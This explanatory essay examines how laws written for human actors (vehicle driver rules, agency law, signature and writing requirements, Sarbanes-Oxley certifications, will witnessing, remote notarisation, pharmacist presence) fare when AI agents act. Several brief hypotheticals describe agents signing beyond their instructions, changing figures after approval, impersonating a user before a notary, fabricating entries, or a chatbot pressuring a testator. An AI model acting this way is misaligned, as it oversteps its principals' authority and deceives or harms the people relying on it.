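# Auditing the law for provisions that assume a human actor, before AI agents act

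## What it means for a law to assume a human actor

Most law regulates conduct, such as signing contracts, driving cars, keeping records, forming intentions and taking care not to hurt others. Legislators wrote most of these rules when only humans could do such things, so they rarely had reason to add that the actor must be human. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human approval of each step, now do some of the same things. When an agent acts, an old rule may forbid something nobody meant to forbid, or fail to cover something its drafters meant to control. Such a rule contains a human assumption, which is a condition, stated or unstated, that the actor is a human being. Lawyers can look for these assumptions in advance through a legal audit, a systematic review of a body of law to find every provision that a given change would block, leave without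 effect or make unclear.

The definition of "driver" in the US vehicle-safety rules assumes a human actor. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) defines the driver as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system", and CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations, showed the same wording in February 2026. The definition applies to the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set equipment rules for new vehicles. A wider review that searched those standards for signs of an assumed human driver also found this definition.

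In November 2015 Google asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) how its safety standards applied to a car Google was designing without a steering wheel or pedals. Google suggested that the agency might treat the word "driver" as meaningless for this car and drop the rules that used it, or treat the software as the driver. NHTSA (2016) replied that no occupant could be the driver, because even a passenger who found the steering mechanism and sat right behind it would have no means of driving. It chose to treat the software as the driver, on the ground that the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving".

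Even with software as the driver, the standards still called for brakes that work by "a foot control" and a headlamp switch that responds to "a simple movement of the driver's hand or foot". One test of the rear view starts from the position of the driver's eyes, and NHTSA noted that the software has none. NHTSA would not ignore the word "foot" in the brake standard and said only a new rulemaking could change it. More than ten years later, in June 2026, NHTSA's press release *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* announced that rulemaking, and NHTSA then gave the public 30 more days to comment on the proposal. Meanwhile, the cars had arrived, and ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reported in July that federal regulators were clearing the way for them.

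### Two meanings of "agent"

Self-driving systems and programs that book holidays or negotiate with suppliers are all AI agents in the sense given above, but none of them is an agent in the legal sense. Using the same word for both causes a good deal of confusion.

DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* takes its definition of agency from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US case law. Agency arises when one person, the principal, agrees that another person, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. Both must be legal persons, meaning humans or entities, such as companies, that can hold rights and duties and be sued. (People also use "principal" more loosely for the person or organisation on whose behalf software acts.) The agent's authority comes from what the principal has said or done, and the agent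 can bind the principal to a contract with a third party within the limits of that authority.

Engineers mean much less by "agent". *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) defines an AI agent as an artificial entity that acts on its environment in pursuit of an objective. It takes in information, acts, observes the result and acts again. A program can meet this definition without consenting to anything and without anyone authorising it to act.

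Riedl and Desai imagine a human agent who is told to spend up to $100 on overnight delivery and spends $150. If that was beyond the agent's authority, the agent owes the principal $50. If the agent is software, there is nobody to owe the $50, so the principal bears the loss unless a contract or a claim against the software's maker shifts it.

US e-commerce statutes make the distinction less clear by using the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts or responds without review by an individual at the time. Kleinberger (2011) calls the label "oxymoronic from an agency law perspective". According to DeMott, the common law treats such a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. An employer can sometimes escape liability for an employee who goes off on a "frolic" of the employee's own, but the user of a malfunctioning program cannot escape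 liability on that ground, because the program is a tool and cannot go on a frolic.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue against some legal scholars' proposal to treat software agents as human ones. They would keep agency law as a list of harms to avoid, such as disloyalty and acts beyond authority, and leave much of the prevention to software engineering, because the incentives and penalties that discipline a human agent do not work on a program. That seems right for design, but it leaves open how a court should apply a statute that already says "agent", "driver" or "person".

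### Stated and unstated assumptions

Some laws show in their wording that they assume a human actor, so a text search can find them. The usual terms are "individual" and "natural person", but references to parts of the body also reveal the assumption. The vehicle standards mention the driver's hand and foot, the "muscular force" that a driver applies to the brakes, and the eye position of a "95th percentile male driver".

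A law can mention a human actor without being defective. California and New York have both passed laws on the most capable AI models that refer to conduct that would be a crime, such as murder or theft, "if" a human had committed it. The drafters had AI in mind, so they used a human as the point of comparison. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) cites the two laws as modest support for holding AI systems to the rules that bind people.

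Unstated assumptions are harder to find because no particular word signals them. Many rules apply only to an actor with a mind. Fraud, for instance, requires an intention to deceive. Lawyers use the term "mental element" for the intent, knowledge or recklessness that a rule requires for liability. Kolt and colleagues warn that such concepts may not suit AI systems, and the Law Commission of England and Wales raised the same difficulty in a 2025 discussion paper.

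Penalties also assume that the offender has something to lose. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that legal sanctions change human behaviour through the body, assets and feelings of the person punished, and that an AI agent has none of these in the ordinary sense. A model may have learned a great deal of law from text, but a fine paid by its operator has no demonstrated effect on the agent's later behaviour unless the operator changes something.

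Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, include record-keeping and consent among the areas of law that assume human conduct. An organisation can normally explain why something happened because a person decided to approve it. If no person takes the decisive step, the organisation loses that explanation. A statute on records can therefore assume a human actor without containing the word "human".

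A rule can also assume that the actor makes human mistakes. The federal motor vehicle safety standards require a display of the selected gear "in view of the driver". NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) explains that the display is required because people forget what gear they are in, or shift into the wrong one, and crash. Software that controls the gearbox already has this information. The word "driver" points to the assumption, but one has to know the reason for the rule to tell whether a vehicle without a human driver still needs the display.

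That reason may not be the only one. The brake standard dates from 1995 and was written, as Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* notes, on the assumption that each vehicle would have a human driver. If the pedal served only that driver, a self-driving car would not need one. But in *Comments on Modernization of FMVSS No 135 To Accommodate ADS Equipped Vehicles*, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA) objected that manual controls have also let first responders move or secure a vehicle in an emergency. The phrase "foot control" does not reveal that second use, so an auditor who deleted it as obsolete would also delete the safeguard.

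### Four ways a provision can fail

When an AI agent takes the place of the assumed human, a provision can go wrong in any of four ways:

- It blocks a lawful use. A rule that brakes must have a foot control keeps a car without pedals off the market, however well the car stops.
- Its duty falls on nobody. An agent who overspends must make good the excess, but a program cannot owe money.
- The actor satisfies its form but not its purpose. A carmaker can keep the glare of a stop lamp out of the software's "eyes", as the standard requires on NHTSA's reading, and still dazzle the person in the left front seat.
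- Its application is unclear. Nobody could say what makes a warning light "visible to" a computer, and NHTSA had no test for it.

People notice some of these failures much sooner than others. When a rule blocks a product, the company behind it has lawyers who can write to the regulator, which is how the definition of "driver" came to the agency's attention. When a duty falls on nobody, there is no such company to raise the problem, and the person who would have benefited from the duty may find out only after the harm. If no legal person is liable for that harm, the result is a liability gap.

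A careless repair can also replace one failure with another. If NHTSA had accepted that "driver" was meaningless in Google's car, it would have removed the obstacle to the design along with every protection that the standards attach to the word. Google had said that it would still fit warning lights for brake or tyre faults, but the next manufacturer might not.

Compliance in form alone matters more in settings other than cars. Suppose a rule requires a human to review certain decisions, and a company gives the job to an employee who has neither the information nor the time to stop anything. The company may still satisfy the rule if it requires only "human review". Artzt and deVadoss consider such a nominal right to intervene insufficient, and count oversight as meaningful only when the reviewer can act before harm occurs.

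Some unclear provisions are trivial. The standards put the tyre-information placard on the "driver's side", and NHTSA has proposed saying "left side" instead for vehicles that have no driver's side.

A provision can fail for one kind of agent and work for another. The gear display is useless in a vehicle without manual controls. A conventional car converted to drive itself keeps its wheel and pedals, so a person may still take over and shift into the wrong gear, and NHTSA's proposed exception leaves the requirement in place for such cars. The same software could be driving both vehicles. Similarly, a shopping program that pays by itself fits the statutory definition of an electronic agent, which depends on the absence of "review or action by an individual". A program that waits for its user to approve the purchase probably does not, at least for that step. An auditor therefore has to ask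 which kinds of agent each provision might apply to, and how much a human still does.

### Why "person" includes a company but not a program

The most important word here is "person", because so many statutory provisions begin with phrases such as "a person must not", "a person who" or "any person may". In most legal systems, the word covers more than human beings. Blycha and colleagues cite the interpretation acts of Australia, the United Kingdom and Singapore, under which "person" includes companies.

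The legal term "person" does not extend to software. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law on electronic records and signatures that nearly every US state has adopted, defines both "person" and "electronic agent". The act counts a corporation as a person but, DeMott notes, not an electronic agent, which the official commentary describes as a machine and the tool of the person who uses it.

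Like a program, a company has no body, but it acts through directors and employees, and the law treats their acts as the company's own. The legal rule that treats an act or a state of mind as that of a particular person is called attribution. If the company breaks the law, its directors and employees can lose their money, their jobs or their liberty. There may also be people behind a program, but no general rule yet determines which of them are responsible for its acts.

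The line between legal persons and things is not fixed. Maritime law holds ships themselves liable in some cases, as DeMott acknowledges, and Kolt and colleagues discuss amending the law to impose duties directly on AI systems. Wyoming and the Marshall Islands recognise certain organisations that run largely on code, though Blycha and colleagues stress that this recognition covers the organisation, not the software inside it. For now, no AI system is a legal person, and most acts of an AI agent have legal effect only if they count as someone else's acts.

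It is sometimes easy to identify who is responsible for what a program does. When a chatbot on Air Canada's website promised a passenger a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed, the airline argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal called the argument "remarkable" and held the airline responsible. The case involved one company and one program on that company's own website, so no one else could plausibly have been responsible.

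DeMott concluded around 2006 that agency doctrine had translated well to the internet. The typewriter comparison held up for programs that worked within limits their users had fixed in advance. It fits less well when one company trains an agent, a second configures it and a third sends it out to deal with strangers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told prospective investors in November 2026 that the law on agents, defective products and negligent professionals had developed "in the context of human decision-making". It added that it might face claims over an agent's actions "even where the customer configured, deployed, or supervised the agent". Blycha and colleagues, who quote the filing, are promoting a registration scheme for AI agents and so have reason to stress the problem, but others see it too. Some banks now block outside AI agents from customer accounts. A former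 head of AI at Morgan Stanley said this was because there is no agreed standard yet for verifying an agent, establishing what the customer authorised it to do, or deciding who is liable when it goes wrong.

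## Signature and writing requirements

A signature ties a document to someone who can answer for it, and statutes require one on guarantees, tax returns, company accounts and many other documents. Most of these requirements assume a human signing with a pen. Computers replaced the pen long before AI agents arrived, and lawmakers responded with some of the earliest legal audits, which dealt with the assumption of paper but not the assumption that the signer is human.

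### What a signature does

Signing identifies the signer, shows that the signer agrees to the contents, and leaves evidence. It also makes the signer pause before committing.

Legislators seldom had to say which of these effects they wanted. Germany's federal government explained in a report to parliament on written-form requirements (Bundesregierung, 2016) that a signed paper achieved all of them automatically, so lawmakers did not need to consider each one, and that they had sometimes required writing only to rule out a spoken statement.

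The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave the best-known account of the purposes of legal form in his 1941 article "Consideration and Form". CALI's *Bargain or Gift?*, part of an online contract law casebook, summarises the three functions he identified. Form provides evidence that an agreement exists. Its cautionary or deterrent function is to discourage rash action. Its channeling function is to give people a recognised way to make a promise binding, so that a court can tell a commitment from mere talk. None of these functions depends on paper. Roman law, for example, had a spoken formality, the *stipulatio*, that was ceremonious enough to impress the terms on the parties and any bystanders.

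The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drew up a similar list for signatures in the 1990s. A signature identifies a person, associates that person with the content of a document and gives "certainty as to the personal involvement of that person in the act of signing". Personal involvement hardly needed separate mention when people signed by hand, but it is the item on the list that is in doubt when an AI agent signs.

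### Four reviews of the paper rules

UNCITRAL first tried to address these requirements in 1985, with a recommendation to governments. Its secretariat had studied whether courts would accept computer records as evidence and found fewer problems than expected. The more serious obstacle to computerised trade was the many rules requiring documents to be signed or on paper. UNCITRAL therefore asked governments to review their rules on computer evidence, written trade documents, handwritten signatures and papers submitted to public authorities. It did not examine or count any national provisions itself.

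The UN General Assembly endorsed the recommendation that December, but little happened. A Norwegian trade committee suggested in a letter to the secretariat that this was because the recommendation said governments needed to update their laws but didn't indicate how.

UNCITRAL addressed signature and writing requirements in its 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, a text for national parliaments to copy. The law rests on functional equivalence, which means identifying the purpose of a formality and accepting anything that serves that purpose equally well. UNCITRAL listed eleven purposes for writing, from keeping a text legible to helping the parties grasp the consequences of a contract, but its test requires only that the information in an electronic message remain accessible for later reference. For signatures, it kept two functions. The method of signing must identify the author and confirm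 that the author approved the content, and it must be as reliable as the message's purpose requires. UNCITRAL had also listed personal involvement among the functions of a signature, but it did not make this a separate condition.

In Britain, section 8 of the *Electronic Communications Act 2000* gave ministers the power to amend paper requirements selectively by order. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2002), government departments had been identifying statutory writing requirements on the assumption that each needed such an order or other amending legislation. In December 2001, the Law Commission of England and Wales published advice that took a different view, and the government changed its approach.

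The Law Commission had asked what "writing" and "signature" already meant. The Interpretation Act 1978 defines writing to include ways of reproducing words "in a visible form", which covers an email that someone can open and read. No general statute defines a signature, but over two centuries the courts had accepted initials, an "X", rubber stamps and printed names. The Law Commission's *Electronic execution of documents* (2018) later explained that these decisions turned on whether the mark showed an intention to authenticate the document. The Commission's advice made this an objective test of whether the signatory's conduct would indicate that intention to a reasonable person. Typing a name under an email passes, as does clicking a button on a website.

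*Electronic commerce*, by Beale and Griffiths, presented maritime and commercial lawyers with the conclusion that general legislative reform was unnecessary. The advice covered only commercial dealings, chiefly international sales and shipping, and it relied on interpreting words, so it produced no count of provisions. Ministers continued to use section 8 where a particular statute needed it, and by 2018 they had made more than 50 orders, mostly about sending notices or information electronically.

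A 2013 German statute gave the government three years to report which written-form requirements in federal administrative law it could do without. Officials searched the federal law database for terms such as "schriftlich" (in writing), "Unterschrift" (signature) and "unterzeichnet" (signed), leaving out tax and finance law, which was already under reform. They found 3,111 provisions and ranked them by use. Of these, 185 applied to more than a million cases, 456 to between 100,000 and a million, and the rest to fewer.

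From May to September 2015, the responsible ministries reviewed the list in a purpose-built online database. For each provision, a ministry first had to consider which functions the written form served, and only then say whether it could be dropped. States, local authorities, associations and other bodies could comment on the same entries and submitted 9,421 opinions. When a ministry wanted to keep the written form in a heavily used provision and most states disagreed, officials raised the provision with the ministry again. They did this for 153 provisions and changed the ministries' minds on 36.

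After removing provisions that had lapsed, that concerned private law or that nobody had reviewed in time, the Bundesregierung was left with 2,872. It judged that 103 needed no particular form and that 483 could allow any electronic procedure. It kept the written form in the other 2,286, or 80 percent. Parliament acted on the findings in March 2017. The Bundesregierung's *Projekte für Bürokratieabbau und Bessere Rechtsetzung* (2017) reported that the resulting statute amended 464 provisions in 68 acts and 114 regulations, and that other legislation had dealt with 18 more. The state of North Rhine-Westphalia ran its own screening of 2,993 passages in 2017 and 2018. It found that about 27 percent no longer needed written form as the only option, according to a paper published by the Landtag NRW, the state parliament.

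Most of the provisions in the 80 percent did not force anyone to use paper, because a general rule already allowed an electronic substitute.

### One general clause or many amendments

A general clause fixes every provision at once, including those nobody has found. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a record or signature may not be denied legal effect "solely because it is in electronic form". The federal E-SIGN statute applies the same principle to interstate commerce, as Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) describes.

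A general clause also covers provisions where the old form served a purpose, so legislators add exceptions. E-SIGN excludes wills, adoption and divorce papers, court documents, and notices of eviction, utility cut-off or dangerous products. Several of these exceptions protect recipients who might never open an email. UNCITRAL likewise expected countries to exclude some requirements meant as warnings, though it urged them to keep the exclusions few. Someone still has to identify which provisions need exceptions, so a general clause reduces the audit but doesn't eliminate it.

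Amending the law provision by provision lets legislators treat each rule differently. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zum Abbau verzichtbarer Anordnungen der Schriftform im Verwaltungsrecht des Bundes* (2017) takes this approach, with separate articles for laws such as the security-vetting act and the regulation on civil servants' working hours. Germany took nearly four years to get from the order for a report to the amending statute.

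Germany's general clause was not enough because it set a high standard for replacing a handwritten signature. A citizen could use a certified digital signature, the online function of the new identity card or a secure mail service called De-Mail, but many people had none of these. An ordinary email did not count, although a fax did. The substitutes were designed to serve every function of a handwritten signature, while an application to sit the master craftsman's exam, for example, needed hardly any of those functions. UNCITRAL had warned against holding electronic users to stricter standards than paper users. In England, too, certified signatures stayed rare, partly because businesses did not want to pay an outside provider for them.

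The English approach needed almost no legislation, but nearly twenty years after the advice, the Law Commission found that some parties still doubted whether they could sign electronically in particular situations. It published a further statement of the law to settle the matter.

The German order of questions seems the most useful part of this for AI agents. A general clause that no act is invalid solely because an AI agent performed it would be quick to write, but it would also cover every provision meant to make a particular human stop and look.

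### Whose intent stands behind an agent's signature

All these reforms changed the forms a signature can take but kept the requirement of intent. Both US statutes define an electronic signature as a sound, symbol or process that a person adopts with the intent to sign, and the English test is whether there was an intention to authenticate. An AI agent is not a legal person, so the intent has to be someone else's.

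A signature applied by an AI agent sometimes plainly counts as the signature of the person who instructed it. If a manager reads a lease and tells an agent to apply the manager's signature, the agent is doing what a clerk with a rubber stamp used to do. English law has long accepted that someone else can make the mark for the signatory. In an 1886 case, a man became a member of a company because another man had signed its founding document for him.

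Standing instructions are harder. Suppose the manager tells the agent to sign any supply renewal under $500 and never sees the documents. The manager intended that renewals be signed but had no intention about this one. Two English cases on email raise a similar issue. In *J Pereira Fernandes v Mehta* (2006), the court held that an email address inserted automatically by the system was not a signature. In *Neocleous v Rees* (2019), a name and contact details that the email program added to every message did count, partly because someone had deliberately set the program to add them. On that reasoning, a standing instruction is probably enough for a valid signature, as long as the document is the kind the manager had in mind.

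The official commentary to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act reaches a similar result for contracts made by machines, stating that "the requisite intention flows from the programming and use of the machine". Proskauer points out that this treats programming and use as expressing one intention. But one party may program an AI agent and another may use it. A developer might, for instance, build a shopping tool to favor a partner's goods over the best value for the user. The rules on contracts formed by software determine how this affects the contract. For signatures, the difficulty is that perhaps neither the developer nor the user meant to approve the particular text that bears the user's name.

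If the agent signs something outside its instructions, no one intended the signature, but it looks the same as an intended one. The objective test protects a recipient who could not have known the difference. A user who wants to deny the signature then has difficulty proving who signed. *Electronic execution of documents* lists technical evidence that can help: the email account or computer used, the location, the password or PIN, the answers to personal questions and the time. An agent working on the user's own machine with the user's own logins can leave all of these traces, so they show that someone used the user's credentials but not that the user was there.

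A message can fail the writing requirement even if it meets the signature requirement. The Law Commission concluded in 2001 that messages exchanged by two computers for automatic processing are not "writing", because they are not in a form that anyone is meant to read. AI agents often write to each other in ordinary sentences that a screen can display, and these would probably count as writing, but a bare string of order codes might not. Both would likely qualify under the UNCITRAL text, which accepts information that a computer or a person can use.

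### Personal certification

Under existing law, an AI agent's signature on most commercial documents can be treated as expressing the intention of a person behind the agent. This is harder when the signer must personally vouch for something.

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 302 requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each annual and quarterly report. Each officer states that he or she has reviewed the report, that to the officer's knowledge it contains no materially untrue statement, and that the financial statements fairly present the company's condition. The officers also take responsibility for the company's internal controls and state that they have evaluated them. Section 906 requires a further written statement. An officer who certifies knowing that the report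 does not meet the section's requirements faces up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if the false certification is wilful.

Securities and Exchange Commission rules forbid an officer to have someone else sign these certifications under a power of attorney, so the example of the clerk with the rubber stamp does not apply here. Functional equivalence does not help either, because it can replace an ink signature but not the facts that the officer is certifying. An officer's statement that "I have reviewed this report" is false if only an agent reviewed it.

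Suppose an agent collects the figures, drafts the quarterly report and files it once the finance chief has pressed "approve". The approval still serves several functions of a signature. It identifies the finance chief if it depends on a credential the agent cannot use, and it shows assent if it is locked to one exact version of the text. The Law Commission mentions a known trick in which the signatory approves one document and another is substituted at the moment of signing. An agent that corrected a figure after approval would have the same effect without any dishonest purpose. The evidence may improve, because a good log records each draft and the time of each step, but the log will not show whether the finance chief read anything.

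Of the purposes a signature serves, making the signer pause is the one AI agents weaken most. An officer who receives a finished report considers the figures only at the moment of approval, instead of arguing over them for a week beforehand, and if the last twenty reports were fine, that moment will be short. Proskauer expects users who grow accustomed to a tool to approve purchases without careful checks. Email raised a similar problem. Reed Smith (2002) warned that people write emails with about as much care as they speak, while contract clauses requiring changes "in writing" assume that writing makes people careful. The law accepted email as writing anyway. That was reasonable for a change to a delivery date, but a certification meant to make two people check the accounts is worth much less if they sign without checking.

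Under section 302, an officer certifies a report's contents only to the best of his or her knowledge, so an officer who knows less can sign more easily. Congress partly addressed this by making officers certify that their controls bring them material information from "others within those entities", which presumably meant staff. It is unclear whether an AI agent is one of these "others". Many companies support the certification by having lower-level managers sign certificates of their own, but an agent could sign one only as a formality. Officers must also disclose any fraud involving management or "other employees" with a significant role in the controls. An agent is not an employee, so if an agent with such a role fabricated entries, the duty to disclose fraud would not clearly apply, though the officers might have to report a weakness in their controls.

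Declarations under penalty of perjury are simpler and more easily undermined when AI agents act. Federal law lets a person replace a sworn affidavit with a written statement that he or she signs and dates as true under penalty of perjury. A person commits perjury by wilfully signing as true a material statement that he or she does not believe. If an agent writes a false declaration and files it over the user's typed name without the user's knowledge, no one has committed perjury, because the user never signed and the law does not treat the program as a person who can believe or disbelieve anything. If the user approves the declaration unread, the user has signed, but a prosecutor must still prove what the user believed about a statement he or she never read. The threat of punishment meant to keep the statement honest is then much weaker.

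US tax law has long dealt with documents that one party prepares and another vouches for. A taxpayer who files through a professional can authorise that professional to enter the taxpayer's PIN as a signature, but must first declare, under penalty of perjury, that he or she has examined the return. A paid preparer must also sign and may be penalised for not doing so. The two signatures cover preparation and approval. When an AI agent prepares the return directly for the taxpayer, the taxpayer's declaration still formally meets the requirement, but nobody signs as preparer.

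## Physical presence

Some laws require a person to be at a certain place, or near enough to someone else to see and hear them, when an act takes place. For example, some documents are valid only if another person watches the signing, and some businesses may operate only under a qualified person who is on the premises or close by. Rules about the driver's seat and the ship's master are similar.

Physical presence serves several purposes, and legislators rarely say which one they intended. A witness can confirm identity by comparing a face with a passport, and may notice signs of pressure, such as a son who keeps answering for his mother. Someone who is present can also intervene immediately, by refusing to sign or by stopping a sale, and is usually within reach of a court or the police if something goes wrong. Meeting in the same room serves all these purposes together, so nobody had to distinguish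 between them until video calls made it possible to serve some without the others.

### Witnessing wills and deeds

In England and Wales, section 9 of the Wills Act 1837 requires the person making a will (the testator) to sign it or acknowledge the signature in front of two witnesses who are present at the same time. Each witness then signs, or acknowledges a signature, in the testator's presence. Witnesses matter more for a will than for most contracts because the testator is dead by the time anyone has to prove the will, and the witnesses may be the only people who can describe the signing.

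The law has long allowed a witness to count as present without being in the same room. The law firm Burges Salmon (2023) cites *Casson v Dade*, in which the court accepted witnessing through a window because a line of sight was enough. During the pandemic the government's *Guidance on making wills using video-conferencing* confirmed that people could witness a will through the window of a vehicle, from a corridor or across a garden.

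The *Wills Act 1837 (Electronic Communications) (Amendment) (Coronavirus) Order 2020* extended "presence" to include "videoconference or other visual transmission". It came into force in September 2020 and applied to wills made since 31 January that year. The testator held the will up to the camera and signed it while the witnesses watched both hand and face live; a recording did not count. The government had ruled out electronic signatures, citing the risk of fraud and undue influence, so the paper will then had to be sent to the witnesses, ideally within 24 hours. They signed it on another call while the testator watched. If the testator died before the witnesses signed, the will had no effect.

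The Law Society's *The use of video witnessing wills through lockdown* surveyed 722 practitioners. Nearly all had drafted wills during the lockdowns, but only 14 percent had used video witnessing. Of those who had, 59 percent reported good experiences and 21 percent bad ones, while 44 percent thought it increased the risk of abuse. Almost three quarters of all respondents said they would not use it after the pandemic, and undue influence was among the difficulties they cited most. The survey included only about a hundred users and collected opinions rather than cases, so it cannot show whether video witnessing led to more abuse.

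The government extended the rule once and let it expire on 31 January 2024. In a statement in Hansard (2024), the minister said that video had always been a last resort, because people using it were more likely to get the formalities wrong or come under undue influence. The minister gave no figures for either risk.

A year later the Law Commission's *Modernising Wills Law* (2025) recommended making electronic wills valid and letting witnesses attend the signing by video. The testator would have to use a "reliable system", which links each signature to its signer, distinguishes the will from copies and protects it against tampering. None of this would show whether a relative was pressuring the testator to sign, and neither would a perfect identity check. According to UKAuthority's *Law Commission says electronic wills should be legalised*, the Commission had already doubted in 2017 that the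 government's Verify identity service would protect testators from undue influence.

A witness in the room may not help much either. The Law Commission observes that undue influence often happens behind closed doors and comes from someone close to the testator. The main remedy it proposes would apply later, in court. If there were reasonable grounds for suspicion, a judge could infer undue influence, and whoever relied on the will would then have to show that the testator had acted freely. Rose (2026) reports in *Minister drops major hint on allowing electronic wills* that the government had not yet published its formal response as of 25 November 2026, though the justice minister said work was "actively progressing".

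The rules differ for deeds, formal documents used to transfer land, among other things. According to *Electronic execution of documents*, people can sign a deed electronically, but a witness must be physically present, even if the witness also signs electronically. Watching over a video call is therefore not enough. The Law Commission left video witnessing of deeds to an industry working group.

An AI agent fits poorly into any of these roles. Section 9 allows "some other person" to sign for the testator, in the testator's presence and at the testator's direction, but an AI agent is not a person. It might serve as a tool that applies the testator's own signature, which the testator then acknowledges in front of the witnesses. This would work only if an electronic will can be valid, which the Law Commission calls unclear under the present Act. If the agent signed alone under a standing instruction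 and the testator never acknowledged the signature, the will would be invalid.

Section 9 refers to "witnesses" without saying that they must be people. A blind person cannot witness a will, but a camera might meet the requirement of sight. The government's guidance also notes a general assumption that a witness has the mental capacity to make a will, which no one attributes to software. A program could store a far better record of the signing than a neighbour would remember ten years later, but it could not testify under oath or explain under questioning why nothing had seemed wrong.

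A software witness would also fall outside the rule against interested witnesses, which voids a gift in a will to a witness or the witness's spouse. If a charity offered free wills and supplied the software that witnessed the signing, a legacy to the charity would probably stand, because the software would receive nothing and has no spouse.

Human witnesses could miss pressure that comes from software because they look for another person in the room. If a chatbot has urged a testator for months to change the will, the testator may still arrive alone and sign calmly.

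### Remote online notarisation

A notary is a state-authorised official who performs acts such as confirming who signed a document. Traditionally, the signer appears before the notary in person. The US National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS, 2023), whose members are state officials, distinguishes two newer practices. In electronic notarisation, the signer is physically present but signs an electronic record. In remote online notarisation, the signer appears over live audio and video.

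Section 14A of the Uniform Law Commission's *Amendments to Revised Uniform Law on Notarial Acts* is the model for state laws on remote notarization. It calls for technology that lets the notary and a "remotely located individual" communicate "simultaneously by sight and sound", and the Iowa Legislature's *Notarial act performed for remotely located individual* uses the same words. Under the model law, a notary who does not already know the signer can use "identity proofing" instead of checking an identity card in person. A third party provides a way to verify who the signer is, and the notary needs at least two different types of proof, such as a set of questions that only the real person is likely to answer correctly, plus a biometric check or an analysis of an identity document.

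The model law also requires an audio-visual recording, and the New Mexico statute on FindLaw requires keeping it for at least ten years. These measures probably establish identity more firmly than a glance at a driving licence, and they certainly leave better evidence.

Oklahoma's rules, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Remote online notarization procedures*, let a notary ask for more information and refuse to act if still unsure of the signer's identity.

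A court's reach over the signer is harder to preserve, because the signer may be in another state or country. Under the regulations in Justia's *New Jersey Administrative Code*, a remote notarial act counts as performed in New Jersey. Under Maryland's statute, on CounselStack, Maryland law determines whether the act is valid, wherever the signer is. Such provisions settle which law applies, but they cannot bring a fraudster back from abroad, although a court can still reach the notary and the recording.

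If an AI agent appeared on the call in place of its user, the act would not meet the statute, which requires an individual. The notary might not notice, though, because software can now imitate a face and a voice. The identity checks are meant to expose a human impostor who lacks the user's information, but an agent with access to the user's files may have a scan of the user's passport and the answers to identity questions, such as old addresses and loan amounts.

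An AI agent cannot be the notary either, because the state commissions only individuals, but it could do most of the notary's work. Companies can already handle identity proofing with their own software, and an agent could then question the signer, assess the answers and give the notary a finished file to approve. Section 14A's definition covers only what the technology must allow, not how much the notary must say or ask. A notary who stayed on the call but left the conversation to the agent might therefore formally comply with the rule. The signer's identity would be no less certain, but the notary would be less likely to notice the signer glancing off camera before each answer.

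### A pharmacist on the premises or on call

Every retail pharmacy in Great Britain needs a "responsible pharmacist", who must secure its safe and effective running. The regulator, the General Pharmaceutical Council, published draft rules for the role in its *Consultation on draft rules and standards for Responsible Pharmacists* (2025). They keep the existing limit of two hours' total absence during a day's business hours. While away, the pharmacist must be contactable by staff and able to return "with reasonable promptness". If that is not practicable, another pharmacist must be available to give advice. The pharmacy must record when each absence begins and ends, and keep the record for at least five years.

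Requiring a pharmacist to be present keeps a competent person close enough to intervene and gives the regulator someone to hold responsible. Concerns about identity and pressure matter little here. An absent pharmacist can advise immediately by telephone but can take over only after travelling back.

Legislation made in December 2025 loosens some related restrictions. Once it is fully in force, pharmacists will be able to authorise registered technicians to dispense medicines or to supervise others who do. Pharmacists can also authorise any team member to hand out checked and bagged prescriptions when no pharmacist is present. The GPhC stresses that the changes do not allow a responsible pharmacist to supervise remotely, and that a pharmacist must still check that each prescription suits the patient.

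The GPhC's proposed standards for this delegation assume a human at every step. The recipient of an authorisation must be competent, "willing to take on the task" and clear about the accountability that comes with it. Both people sign, and a technician may refuse. An AI agent cannot register as a pharmacist or technician, and the draft rules define pharmacy staff as persons, so an agent could not supervise or accept an authorisation.

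Software might, though, be better than an on-call pharmacist at stopping dangerous sales, because an agent connected to the till and the medicine cabinet could block one in a second. It would be less useful to a customer who collapsed at the counter. It also has no professional standing to lose, whereas the GPhC can investigate a pharmacist's fitness to practise.

The on-call rule also assumes, less obviously, that a person in the shop will notice trouble and call, because it requires the pharmacist to be contactable "by other pharmacy staff". If an AI agent ran the counter during the absence, the pharmacist could be contactable the whole time and never be told about a problem.

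### Whether remote presence already solved the problem

Courts have accepted presence through a window, legislators have accepted it by video link, and US states have built a system that may identify signers better than meeting in person did. One could conclude that the law has already solved the problem of absence, and that functional equivalence should work for presence as it did for paper. Anything that can identify the signer, detect pressure on them and stop the process would then satisfy a presence requirement, whether or not it is human.

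These reforms changed where the human had to be, but still required one. The pandemic order required living witnesses to watch over the link in real time. Section 14A connects a notary with an individual remotely. A pharmacist who leaves the shop stays on call or arranges for another pharmacist to be on call. Legislators only had to decide whether a human could do the same job from a distance, so they never had to consider what the job would be without a human.

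The reply is right that none of the existing rules would accept an AI agent as witness, notary or responsible pharmacist. But the reforms showed that the purposes of presence can be separated, and that some need less human involvement than others. Notaries already rely on outside tools to establish identity, and recordings preserve evidence that used to depend on memory.

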